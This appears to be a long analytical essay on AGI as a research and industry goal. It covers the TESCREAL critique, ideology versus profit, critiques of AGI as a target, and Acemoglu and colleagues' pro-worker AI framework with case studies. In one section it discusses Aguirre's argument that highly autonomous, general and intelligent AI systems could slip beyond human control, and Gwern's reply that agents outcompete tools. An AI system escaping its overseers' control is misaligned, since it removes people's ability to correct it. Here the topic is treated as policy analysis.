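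The eugenics argument starts with Francis Galton and his followers, who wanted to improve the human population by getting people with "desirable" traits to have more children and preventing others from having any. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. A second wave followed when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. First-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, which connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in a 1957 essay, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Modern transhumanists generally want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves, an approach philosophers call "liberal eugenics". Torres thinks this approach would restrict freedom in practice.

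According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres think the movements have common roots and some of the same members, and expect technology to bring either a utopia or an apocalypse. Gebru and Torres also find the old discriminatory attitudes throughout the community, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Several billionaires have supported the movements. On this account, AGI is the superior being that transhumanists hoped to create, and building it continues the eugenic project by other means.

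Some of these links are well documented, including Huxley's career and an email to the Extropian mailing list in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence. (He has apologised for using a racial slur in it, but Torres notes that he did not retract the claim.) In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres also quotes Bostrom's worry that less intelligent people might outbreed more intelligent ones. Bostrom listed this among the risks to humanity's future, and the worry would have been familiar to Galton's followers.

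The step to AGI is much weaker. Eugenicists tried to decide which people should be born, and building a machine does not do that. The two projects plausibly share the idea that intelligence is a single quantity by which minds can be ranked, and AGI's name, which echoes the *g* factor, gives this some support. But the Dartmouth researchers were already trying to simulate intelligence when Huxley wrote his essay, so Gebru and Torres would need to show that later laboratories got their goal from transhumanism and not from that older programme. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a similar objection, calling the concept highly polemical and saying that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging it.

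### What the movements disagree about

The best-known reply is the writer Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the label describes a real set of shared assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Outsiders who listen to Silicon Valley debates about AI may miss these assumptions, which both sides share. Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both hold them, just as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections.

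But someone can take part in a conversation without accepting all its premises, and Brennan thinks Torres repeatedly confuses taking part with agreeing. An effective altruist may worry about AI but reject transhumanism, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of these movements. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist, although the acronym groups him with them as an ally. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh go further and call the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which favours human enhancement. He and Sennesh also discussed the acronym and the case for a different kind of futurism on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

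Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working towards AGI holds these views, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race. That is reasonable, since founders and funders can set a company's direction while most of its staff think about something else. But a list of affiliations is not enough to support the claim. They have to show that the beliefs changed particular decisions about what to fund or build.

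The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen is a larger problem for the claim. Yudkowsky thinks an AGI built with current knowledge would kill everyone, so he wants research paused indefinitely and supports military strikes to prevent AGI. Andreessen wants AGI as soon as possible because he thinks AI could cure diseases and people will die if it is delayed. If the same ideology led both men to these positions, it cannot by itself explain why companies are building AGI, and at most explains why both men consider it so important.

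That may still have been enough to cause a race. Anyone who thinks AGI will decide humanity's future, and does not trust others to build it safely, has a reason to build it first. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Altman's remarks about Yudkowsky fit that argument well. So the opposition of many people who take AGI seriously is good evidence against a shared plan, but weaker evidence against shared influence.

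Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever they think about distant generations. If that is right, examining the forecasts of people who pursue or fear AGI is the way to challenge them, and researching the history of their movements will not help much.

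Where an idea came from does not determine whether it is good. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) notes that some critics use the influence of these ideologies to deny the moral and intellectual legitimacy of research on making AI safe, but a safety method can work even if its inventor has repugnant opinions. The same applies to AGI. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Will Douglas Heaven (2025) described a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything as a dream "unmoored from reality". Whether anyone can build one is a technical question, and GPT-5's 57% on the ten-ability test is more relevant to it than Goertzel's manifesto. Brennan makes a similar mistake in the other direction by arguing at the end that Torres's criticism comes from a rejection of technological progress. Torres could be right about who funded DeepMind even if it does.

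Origins do matter for a narrower purpose. If AGI became the goal because a few people wanted it and had money, nobody should treat it as the natural or inevitable direction of research. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) discusses work by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists seem to limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. That would help explain how a fringe goal could become unquestioned. The explanation doesn't require researchers to believe in cosmism, only to depend on the same funders.

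### Telling ideology apart from incentives

If the pursuit of AGI is mainly a matter of belief, then argument, new research prizes or different funders might change the direction of the field. If companies pursue it mainly because replacing workers is profitable, persuading their founders would achieve little, because competitors would carry on. In the Truthdig essay, Torres says that profit obviously drives Microsoft and Google but is only part of the explanation, and that the ideologies are no less integral. The claim that both causes are essential is hard to test without cases where only one is present.

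OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit to pursue AGI, which is a strange choice for people who mainly want money. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm with capped investor returns because it needed capital, and in 2025 it removed the cap. Its goal remained AGI throughout. This suggests that belief mattered at the start and that commercial incentives grew stronger as research costs rose.

The events of November 2023 support the same conclusion, although less clearly. OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board did not give a disagreement over AGI as its reason, so the episode should not be treated as a simple contest between ideology and money. But it does show that people close to one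 of these movements could hold formal control of the company and still lose to its employees and largest investor.

Investors often accept years of losses when they expect a big return, so large losses are not good evidence of ideology. A laboratory that repeatedly turned down a more profitable product would be better evidence. For example, if its managers expected a profit of $3 billion from an assistant for nurses and $2 billion from an autonomous system that needed the same engineers, profit would not explain a decision to build the autonomous system.

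Even this test has a serious flaw, because beliefs affect the estimates. A manager who thinks AGI is five years away may value the autonomous system at $200 billion because it would bring the company closer to owning the most valuable technology in history. Choosing it is then profitable by the manager's own calculation, so ideology and incentive are almost impossible to separate from inside the company. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine (2025)*, a study of how AI executives talk, describes a broader belief that could have this effect, that technology is the main force behind social change and the best way to solve problems. An executive could hold that belief without any interest in immortality or settling space.

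Comparisons across places and industries avoid this problem better. In one fairly clear case, European manufacturers adopted industrial robots faster than American ones in many industries, and neither group needed Extropian influence to do so. Even by the critics' account, most automation came too early for the ideology to have caused it. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement's enormous influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015, when nearly all of the fall in US labour's share of income had already happened. Siddarth and colleagues also acknowledge that the automation of earlier decades did not rely on the tools people now call AI, though they trace it to a robotics tradition that grew out of older AI research.

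This is strong evidence that firms automate without ideology. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, since a welding robot is designed for a narrow task. For AGI the most useful comparison may be China, where DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, also describes AGI as its aim. Its founders had no obvious part in the Californian movements, but they could have copied the goal from OpenAI, in which case the movements' goal would have spread without their philosophy. A better test would compare companies that have similar customers and costs but whose leaders disagree about AGI, and check whether those whose leaders believe in the goal sell more systems that work without people. If the products are much the same, the founders' beliefs in 2010 have little bearing on what happens to workers now.

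## The case that AGI is a poor target for research and safety

Some critics object to AGI as a goal for reasons that don't depend on its effect on pay or its dubious history. Some think it encourages poor science, and others think a machine that met the definition would be too dangerous to build.

### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) give the fullest scientific criticism of AGI as a research goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

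People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they use one word for different goals without noticing. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, stood beside Donald Trump at the White House and said AGI was coming "very, very soon". In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, wondered what listeners thought he meant. His statement would be a forecast about work under the definition in OpenAI's charter, but about profits under the one in its reported contract with Microsoft.

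Researchers end up "supercharging bad science" when they build experiments on concepts too vague to test. In one example, researchers cited a model's ability to link objects to their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination" without asking whether that ability resembled human imagination. A scientist testing a hypothesis should know beforehand which result would refute it. But if the hypothesis is that a system is a step towards AGI, researchers can count almost any improvement as support afterwards.

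"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as a technical one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of "universal intelligence", for instance, rates an agent by how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. A laboratory that adopts this mathematical measure as a target is also making a value judgment that success at goals of any kind makes a machine better.

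In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives select the goal. Neural networks returned to favor in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count OpenAI's definition of AGI as an example of a goal lottery because it reduces scientific and social questions to economic value.

Developers build up "generality debt" when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. In Mitchell's example, they collect newspapers, social media posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats as training data and call the mixture "general". Because nobody has examined what the system learned from this data, it is hard to predict where the system will fail.

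The last trap is "normalized exclusion", or leaving out people who know the subject or will have to live with the product. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, gives the example of a *Nature* paper reporting that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticised the paper for overlooking systematic errors. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think developers are more likely to leave out such experts if they believe they are building an expert in everything.

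All of these problems also occur in AI research unrelated to AGI, a point Blili-Hamelin made to Hendrix about the bad-science problems. The paper supports its claim that AGI makes them worse with examples rather than measurements. Comparing how often results hold up in papers that invoke AGI and in similar papers that don't would provide much stronger evidence.

The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals in many ways, and let more disciplines and affected communities help choose them. The call for specific goals is the most convincing. Mitchell used to work on assistive technology, which aims to help a particular person. She advises policymakers to ask what a system should be useful for and what would show that it is. For example, a team building a speech device can count how many words a minute its users manage.

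The call for many goals is a weaker argument against AGI, because it would also have protected AGI research when hardly anyone took it seriously. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also suggest that, if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit people. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, although they can reply that there are established ways to check whether a product meets its users' needs.

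Defenders of AGI can answer the charge of vagueness by defining the term better. The ten-ability test gives a score, and developers could see from GPT-5's zero for long-term memory a specific ability it lacked. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work may avoid some of the traps, but they doubt that a careful definition can compete with the public's existing associations with the word. They may be right about the public, but researchers who use a published test can at least say what they mean by progress.

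### Whether anything is general

A different objection is that the target does not exist. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that even human intelligence is not general. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player in history, but it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. Evolution made people good at learning what helped their ancestors survive, which did not include chess.

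Hassabis replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He thinks a brain can in principle learn anything a computer could, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, which suggests that this part of the dispute is mostly about what "general" means.

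Their case for specialised systems matters more in practice. It relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. They add that a system with limited resources has less for each task when it has to cover more tasks. AlphaFold became very good at predicting protein structures because its designers worked on nothing else, and they would not expect a system that also folded laundry to match it.

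The theorem only weakly supports this, because "every possible problem" includes an enormous number with no pattern to learn, which nobody wants to solve. Useful tasks often have a lot in common. For example, contracts and medical notes are both written in English, so a system that learns to read one can more easily learn to read the other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and that it does harm when they compete.

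General systems have beaten specialised ones at some specialised work. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, with careful prompting but no extra medical training, outscored a Google model tuned for medicine on standard sets of medical questions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, gave Musser a possible reason in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Predicting the next word of a text is a narrow task, but doing it well requires a lot of knowledge about the world, which the model can then use for other tasks.

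Other well-known successes are harder to classify. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules, and beat the leading program in each. But each trained copy played only one game, so the general method produced three specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues have no objection to this. They agree with the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods making good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They say designers may need to know less about proteins over time but will still do better by training a system on proteins.

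They want to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns, but they don't define "useful", so they don't settle which tasks to time.

They therefore reject the term AGI but keep superhuman performance as the aim. "Any task people can do" is also broader than the definition in OpenAI's charter. An insurer's clerks would lose their jobs whether they were replaced by twenty specialised programs or a single general one. The proposal is about how to build machines that outperform people, and it does not answer the objection that such machines should not be built.

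### A promise that excuses present costs

The AI Now Institute makes a more political objection, that the prospect of AGI lets companies and governments avoid answering for what AI does now. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate because people are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. By his reasoning, the world should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. This could justify using almost any amount of electricity, since the argument doesn't include how or when AGI would help. The institute notes that people who promoted technical fixes in the past at least had to show how the technology would work.

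The belief that one company or another is bound to build AGI also gives governments an excuse not to regulate, since regulating any single company looks pointless. In a Tech Policy Press essay, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender call AGI "a means to avoid accountability" for businessmen collecting billions in private investment and public money.

Part of the institute's case is out of date. It describes AI models as shallow and cites an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have become far more capable since then. But the point about accountability does not depend on AI being weak. If a scheduling program gives nurses unsafe shifts, its developer should fix it whether or not a later version will cure cancer.

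Not every promise of future benefits is an evasion, because all research needs money before it has results. But when a company uses a future benefit to justify spending or harm today, it is reasonable to check whether it says how large the benefit will be, when the benefit will arrive, and what the company will do if it doesn't.

### Tools instead of agents

The safety objection takes more seriously the possibility that companies could soon build AGI. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argues that governments should prevent this. He says the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.

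An auction-bidding program acts on its own, but it does only one thing and is not very clever. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Systems that combine two of the traits are more useful and more dangerous. A driverless car, for example, is autonomous and skilled. It can kill someone, but its makers can anticipate most of the ways that might happen. A system with all three traits could pursue a goal in any field, by methods nobody had thought of and faster than anyone could follow. Aguirre thinks people could not control such a system, and that the same combination would let it replace workers wholesale.

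He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that lack at least one of the traits and stay under human control. These could still be very powerful. AlphaFold used about a 100,000th of the computation that went into GPT-4, so tools like it would fit easily under his proposed legal caps on computation. He would also make developers of systems with all three traits strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would be exempt.

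Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer. He also expects a lot of job displacement even without AGI, so a tool that is safe by his definition may not be good for workers.

The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent researcher Gwern. It answers Holden Karnofsky's earlier proposal for tool AI modeled on Google Maps. Both tools and agents work out the best action, but a tool shows it to the user while an agent carries it out. Gwern thinks customers will usually prefer the agent, because people want to reach their destination more than they want excellent advice about the route.

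Human approval also takes time. Suppose software takes 30 minutes to process an insurance claim and a person takes another 30 to check the result. However fast the software gets, each claim still takes at least 30 minutes, so the insurer can at most double its speed. A competitor that drops the check does not have this limit. Gwern adds that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine or which experiment to run learns more efficiently than one that has to use whatever data it is given. When acting would not help, an agent can choose not to act and so do as well as a tool.

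*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the commercial argument and calls the incentives "inexorable". Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate their size in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND. He simulated an economy from 2025 to 2045 and found that it grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster (median 2.6) with autonomous agents than with tools alone. Much of this gap comes from the model's setup, in which population growth limits the tool economy while the agent economy can copy its workers and researchers. He also assumes that the agents are safe, which Aguirre doubts. The result is better evidence of why companies would want agents than of what society would gain from them.

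Gwern describes what an unrestrained market would do, and Aguirre proposes restraints. Suppose a tool would earn a company $10 million a year and an agent $14 million, but the agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage. Under strict liability, the expected damages are $10 million a year, so the agent is worth only $4 million and the company picks the tool. But if the company has only $200 million to lose, its expected loss is $2 million, so the agent is worth $12 million and the company picks the agent. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent very large harms, so he also wants regulation and caps.

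It is less clear that these measures would hold. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one of the three traits tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He expects caps to become harder to enforce as hardware gets cheaper, and thinks some measures will need international agreement. So Gwern gives good reason to think tools will lose without regulation, but much weaker reason to think regulation could not protect them for a while.

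### Whether dropping the word changes anything

Many executives have backed away from the term AGI since 2025. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by the summer was calling it "not a super-useful term". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects similar remarks from others, including Dario Amodei, who said he had always disliked the term, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who called it outdated.

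Goldman links the retreat partly to the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that August. A year later, when OpenAI had a stronger model to sell, Brockman was using the term again, although Siegler quotes him as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Within a month, Trump and several technology executives were promoting another label, "SI", for superintelligence. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes this as an effort to change the story around AI. Use of the term AGI seems to depend more on marketing than on research.

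The term AGI once had legal force. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that, under a clause in the two companies' agreement, achieving AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The companies dropped the clause in April 2026, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032. The change gave both companies less reason to argue about what counts as AGI, but it does not require OpenAI to build anything different.

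Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, suspects that Altman disowned the term to avoid regulation, and told Goldman that companies are smarter to discuss AGI privately with their investors. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, thinks companies escape accountability by using the term. Both could be right, since the claims that impress investors may also alarm regulators.

Replacing the term "AGI" would change what gets built only if the new goal led developers to do different work. A team trying to halve the time nurses spend on paperwork, for example, would have to study how nurses work. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI moved from talking about AGI to talking about an AI capable of autonomous research. That goal is more specific, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, but it still means building a machine to do work that people do now.

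## What counts as pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues want companies to put more effort into pro-worker AI, so developers, employers and governments would need a way to recognise it. They define a technology as pro-worker if it expands what workers can do and, in doing so, makes their skills and expertise more valuable. Many good tools meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a translation app lets a hotel receptionist talk to guests in 30 languages, but it makes knowing those languages less valuable.

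### Five types of technology

The framework sorts technologies by how they change the division of tasks between people and machines. Most of the examples come from an electrician's work.

| Type | Example | Productivity | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Rises | Rises or falls | Little change | Ambiguous |
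| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Rises | Rises or falls | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Rises | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Device that reads blood oxygen | Rises | Rises for newcomers, may fall for existing experts | Rises or falls | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Rises | Rises | Rises | Yes |

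An ordinary productivity tool doesn't automatically count as pro-worker. An electric cable stripper gives an electrician no new kind of work and may not raise her pay. The same is true of an AI assistant that helps an accountant file more tax returns a day. Upgrading the cable stripper has similar effects to buying the first one, so the distinction between labour-augmenting and capital-augmenting technology matters little here.

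A cable-installing robot takes over a task from electricians. Even if cheaper wiring leads customers to order far more of it, they won't need electricians to install it. As with the screenwriters and their word processors, the harm to workers depends on whether the machine takes over expertise they were paid for.

Expertise-levelling technology lets less expert workers do tasks that once needed more expert ones. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen used to take someone to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. A medical technician with a pulse oximeter can now do it alone in moments. The medical technician becomes more valuable, while the others become less scarce unless they can move to harder work.

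Ethernet, fibre optics and lighting that responds to people in a room made the cabling in buildings much more complicated, and people had to learn to plan, install and maintain it. In the task model, technologies that create new tasks like these for people raise *s*, the share of tasks that people do. Acemoglu and colleagues call only this type of technology "unambiguously pro-worker".

New tasks help workers only if the expertise they require is scarce. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that this work was arguably new but paid poorly because most people could already do it or learn it quickly. A product that creates new tasks can also destroy old ones, as the car did when it gave work to mechanics and took it from stable hands. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that most real technologies combine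 several types, so very few real products will be unambiguous.

### How much work is new

New tasks have nevertheless been a large source of employment. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 60% of US workers in 2018 worked in specialities that the Census Bureau had added to its list of job titles since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

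The list contains tens of thousands of titles, which census staff use to classify people's descriptions of their jobs. They add a title once enough people report it, so a new title doesn't always mean a new activity. "Sommelier", for example, entered the list only in 2010. The list doesn't record how many people hold each title, so the 60% is an approximation. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, the method would count 5% of its workers as doing new work.

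A later study, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by matching workers' own job descriptions to the list. According to the MIT Stone Center, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. Part of the gap between 18% and 60% comes from leaving out three decades of new titles, and part may come from the better method.

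The 2024 study also used patents to examine which inventions lead to new work. It compared the text of each patent with the tasks that workers in an occupation perform, and separately with what the occupation produces. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat resembled the tasks of laundry workers, so it counted as automation. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails resembled what nail technicians sell, so it counted as augmentation. ("Augmentation" here means improving or extending an occupation's output, which is narrower than making its workers faster.)

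Augmentation patents led to new job titles and more employment in the occupations they matched, while automation patents reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. The same occupations tended to receive both kinds, which makes the difference more convincing. The difference also held when Autor and colleagues used only the patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which was meant to rule out the possibility that growing occupations simply attract more inventors. So the framework's distinction seems to be real, at least for averages over whole occupations and decades.

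### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and avionics technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training and must either pass federal exams or work under someone who has. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that could help with this kind of work.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator would make aircraft maintenance so easy that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it. Workers would wear a hard hat fitted with cameras, microphones and heat sensors, and would only have to follow the software's instructions. Airlines would have no reason to pay $79,000 for expertise they no longer needed, so pay would fall even if they hired more mechanics. Airlines and passengers would gain, as would people who could leave worse-paid jobs to maintain aircraft.

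The AMT Assistant, named after the mechanics' job title, would need a trained user. A mechanic would upload photographs, diagnostic data and notes, and the software would suggest tests and repairs and complete the paperwork. It would also generate practice cases, like a flight simulator. Mechanics could deal with rarer and more complex faults. Junior mechanics could also take on work that only senior ones used to do, though the senior mechanics might not welcome the competition.

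AMT Liftoff would train aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and then support them on the job. In this example, spaceflight is growing quickly and has almost no technicians yet, so the mechanics would not displace existing workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call this tool unequivocally pro-worker, but suspect that such tools are rare.

The Assistant and Liftoff would do much the same things, including simulated practice and advice during a repair. They differ in who loses, mainly because of the labour market. If spaceflight stopped growing, Liftoff would mostly increase competition among existing technicians. Even if growth continued, today's trainees would eventually become incumbents, and a Liftoff II that trained people faster would threaten them. Acemoglu and colleagues say this worries them less, because most people dislike competition in practice and pro-worker AI cannot change that.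 This is reasonable, but an airline could say the same to the senior mechanics who object to the Assistant.

### Five examples and their evidence

The paper also describes five tools that it considers pro-worker or potentially so. Only the one for couriers comes with published evidence about pay.

Schneider Electric, a French company, built a language-model tool that helps electricians and engineers find faults. Engineers with graduate degrees used to read sensor data and help tickets from factories, write maintenance reports and translate them for clients. The tool now drafts and translates the reports, and engineers correct them. It has reportedly halved the average time a report takes. An automation tool would also save that time, so the pro-worker claim relies on engineers using it for harder assignments that were previously out of reach, which Acemoglu and colleagues interpret as new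 tasks. They expect a positive effect on wages but have no wage data.

Empowerment Companion is an assistant for cleaners, developed by a start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities in the Pacific Northwest. It turns work orders into prompts for each worker, such as a video about removing a grease stain. It then checks the result against the contract with a camera and sends the worker back if something is wrong. The paper gives no outcome data. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the tool with Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the technology differs little and that the difference is in intention, since the Companion's designers want to support workers' autonomy and Amazon apparently wants central control. They cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the Companion like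 Flex.

I'd expect many employers at least to try.

**The teacher's aid.** This tool would use short quizzes and live classroom information to work out what each pupil finds difficult, then suggest groups and lesson plans that the teacher could ignore. The hypothesis, for now, is that teachers would need new expertise to teach in this more flexible way, and that schools might want more teachers. The tool did not yet exist when the paper appeared in February 2026, but Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson were helping to develop it, with plans to test it in a large Indian state and then in Kenya and Nigeria.

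Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office have to find earlier inventions that resemble the one in an application. With keyword searches, this could mean spending a whole day going through thousands of documents. A tool called More Like This finds documents that are conceptually similar to one the examiner has already chosen, even if they use different words. By June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features, but this figure does not show the effect on pay or the quality of patents. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker, provided that examiners use it to make deeper comparisons. If examiners only do the same work faster, it may simply save labour.

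**Speech tools for couriers.** Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, which is a serious problem for couriers who cannot hear. In mid-2022, one of the country's two main delivery platforms introduced a system that lets couriers choose or type a message for an AI voice to deliver by phone. In *Empowering Inclusive Work*, Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) compared the change in performance among deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers with the change among couriers without disabilities. This comparison would cancel out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rise in demand for takeaways.

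In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), Chen and Hoffman said that deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers had earned about 10% less an hour before the change, and that the tool closed a third of this gap. It also closed about two-thirds of the gap in bad ratings, for which couriers pay fines, and three-quarters of the gap in speed at the delivery stage. The benefits went mainly to couriers with profound hearing loss. (The pro-worker paper, citing an earlier version, reports that the ratings gap closed completely.)

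This is good evidence that AI can raise the pay of disadvantaged workers. It is much weaker evidence for new task creation, because most couriers already phoned customers. Under the framework's categories, the tool looks closer to expertise-levelling. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that readers may wonder whether it fits, and answer that it makes the couriers' other skills more valuable. The comparison also measures a narrowing gap, so it cannot show whether other couriers lost orders to colleagues who had become faster.

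The case also slightly weakens the argument that the market neglects such tools. The platform introduced this one because it was profitable, and its rival soon copied it. Hoffman suggested that for rarer disabilities, the profit might be too small to attract a company even when society would benefit greatly.

### Whether expertise can spread and gain value

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition contains a paradox. Expertise pays well when it is scarce, but expanding what workers can do tends to make it less scarce. He compares expertise-levelling technology with education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and teaching everybody else ended their advantage. By this definition, education is not clearly pro-worker. Gans doubts that Acemoglu and colleagues, who are teachers, would accept that conclusion.

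The two halves of the definition can conflict, but they don't have to, because pay depends on demand as well as supply. Suppose 1,000 mechanics can repair an engine and airlines need 1,000. A tool that lets another 500 people do the repair will push pay down. But suppose airlines adopt a new kind of engine that needs 2,000 specialists, and a tool helps the 1,000 mechanics learn to repair it. The mechanics gain a new skill that is still scarce, so it can command higher pay. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish this kind of new work from "more work", meaning more of what people already do. That distinction answers the logical objection that the two halves must conflict.

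There is evidence that new work pays more for this reason, and that the advantage fades. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) reports that, in the study that used workers' own job descriptions, people in new work earned about 1.8% more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium was about 4.7% for job titles introduced between 2000 and 2018, but slightly negative for titles from the 1970s. These figures leave out anything a worker gains by moving to a better-paid occupation, so they probably understate the value of new work as a whole.

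The fading premium supports both Gans's point that expertise loses value as it spreads and Acemoglu and colleagues' point that new work can replace the lost value, though new work has to keep arriving. The NBER summary also covers research by Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Pascual Restrepo, who counted 25 to 30 new technologies a year in the United States before 1970 and nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s. They argue that this surge explains much of the rise in graduates' relative pay between 1980 and 2010, because graduates learn new technologies faster. The number of graduates was growing during the same period, so their expertise gained value even as it became more common.

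The comparison with education still counts against the framework, which would class teaching people to read as ambiguous because it mostly spreads an existing skill. Acemoglu and colleagues can fairly reply that "ambiguous" does not mean "bad", since they say explicitly that a technology can fail their test and still be socially desirable. But then the test is a poor guide to what deserves public support. They themselves propose loosening licensing rules so that nurse practitioners with better tools can do some of doctors' work, which is expertise-levelling.

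### When automating one job opens another

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, make a related objection to judging AI by whether it automates. If a machine takes over a task that only a few people can do, many others may be able to enter the occupation, so technology that automates some people's work can also augment the work of others.

Their model has two tasks, which I'll illustrate with numbers. Serving a customer takes an hour of specialised work, such as diagnosis, and an hour of ordinary work, such as care. The service is worth $200 if a specialist does both. Two other workers, who cannot diagnose, can earn $60 an hour elsewhere. Everyone works for two hours. If one party diagnoses and another provides the care, some information is lost and the service is worth only $150. Without AI, the specialist therefore does best by working alone.

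Now suppose an AI can do the diagnosis for $60. All three people can spend both hours on care, serving six customers instead of one. Each customer pays $150, of which $60 covers the AI and $90 goes to the worker.

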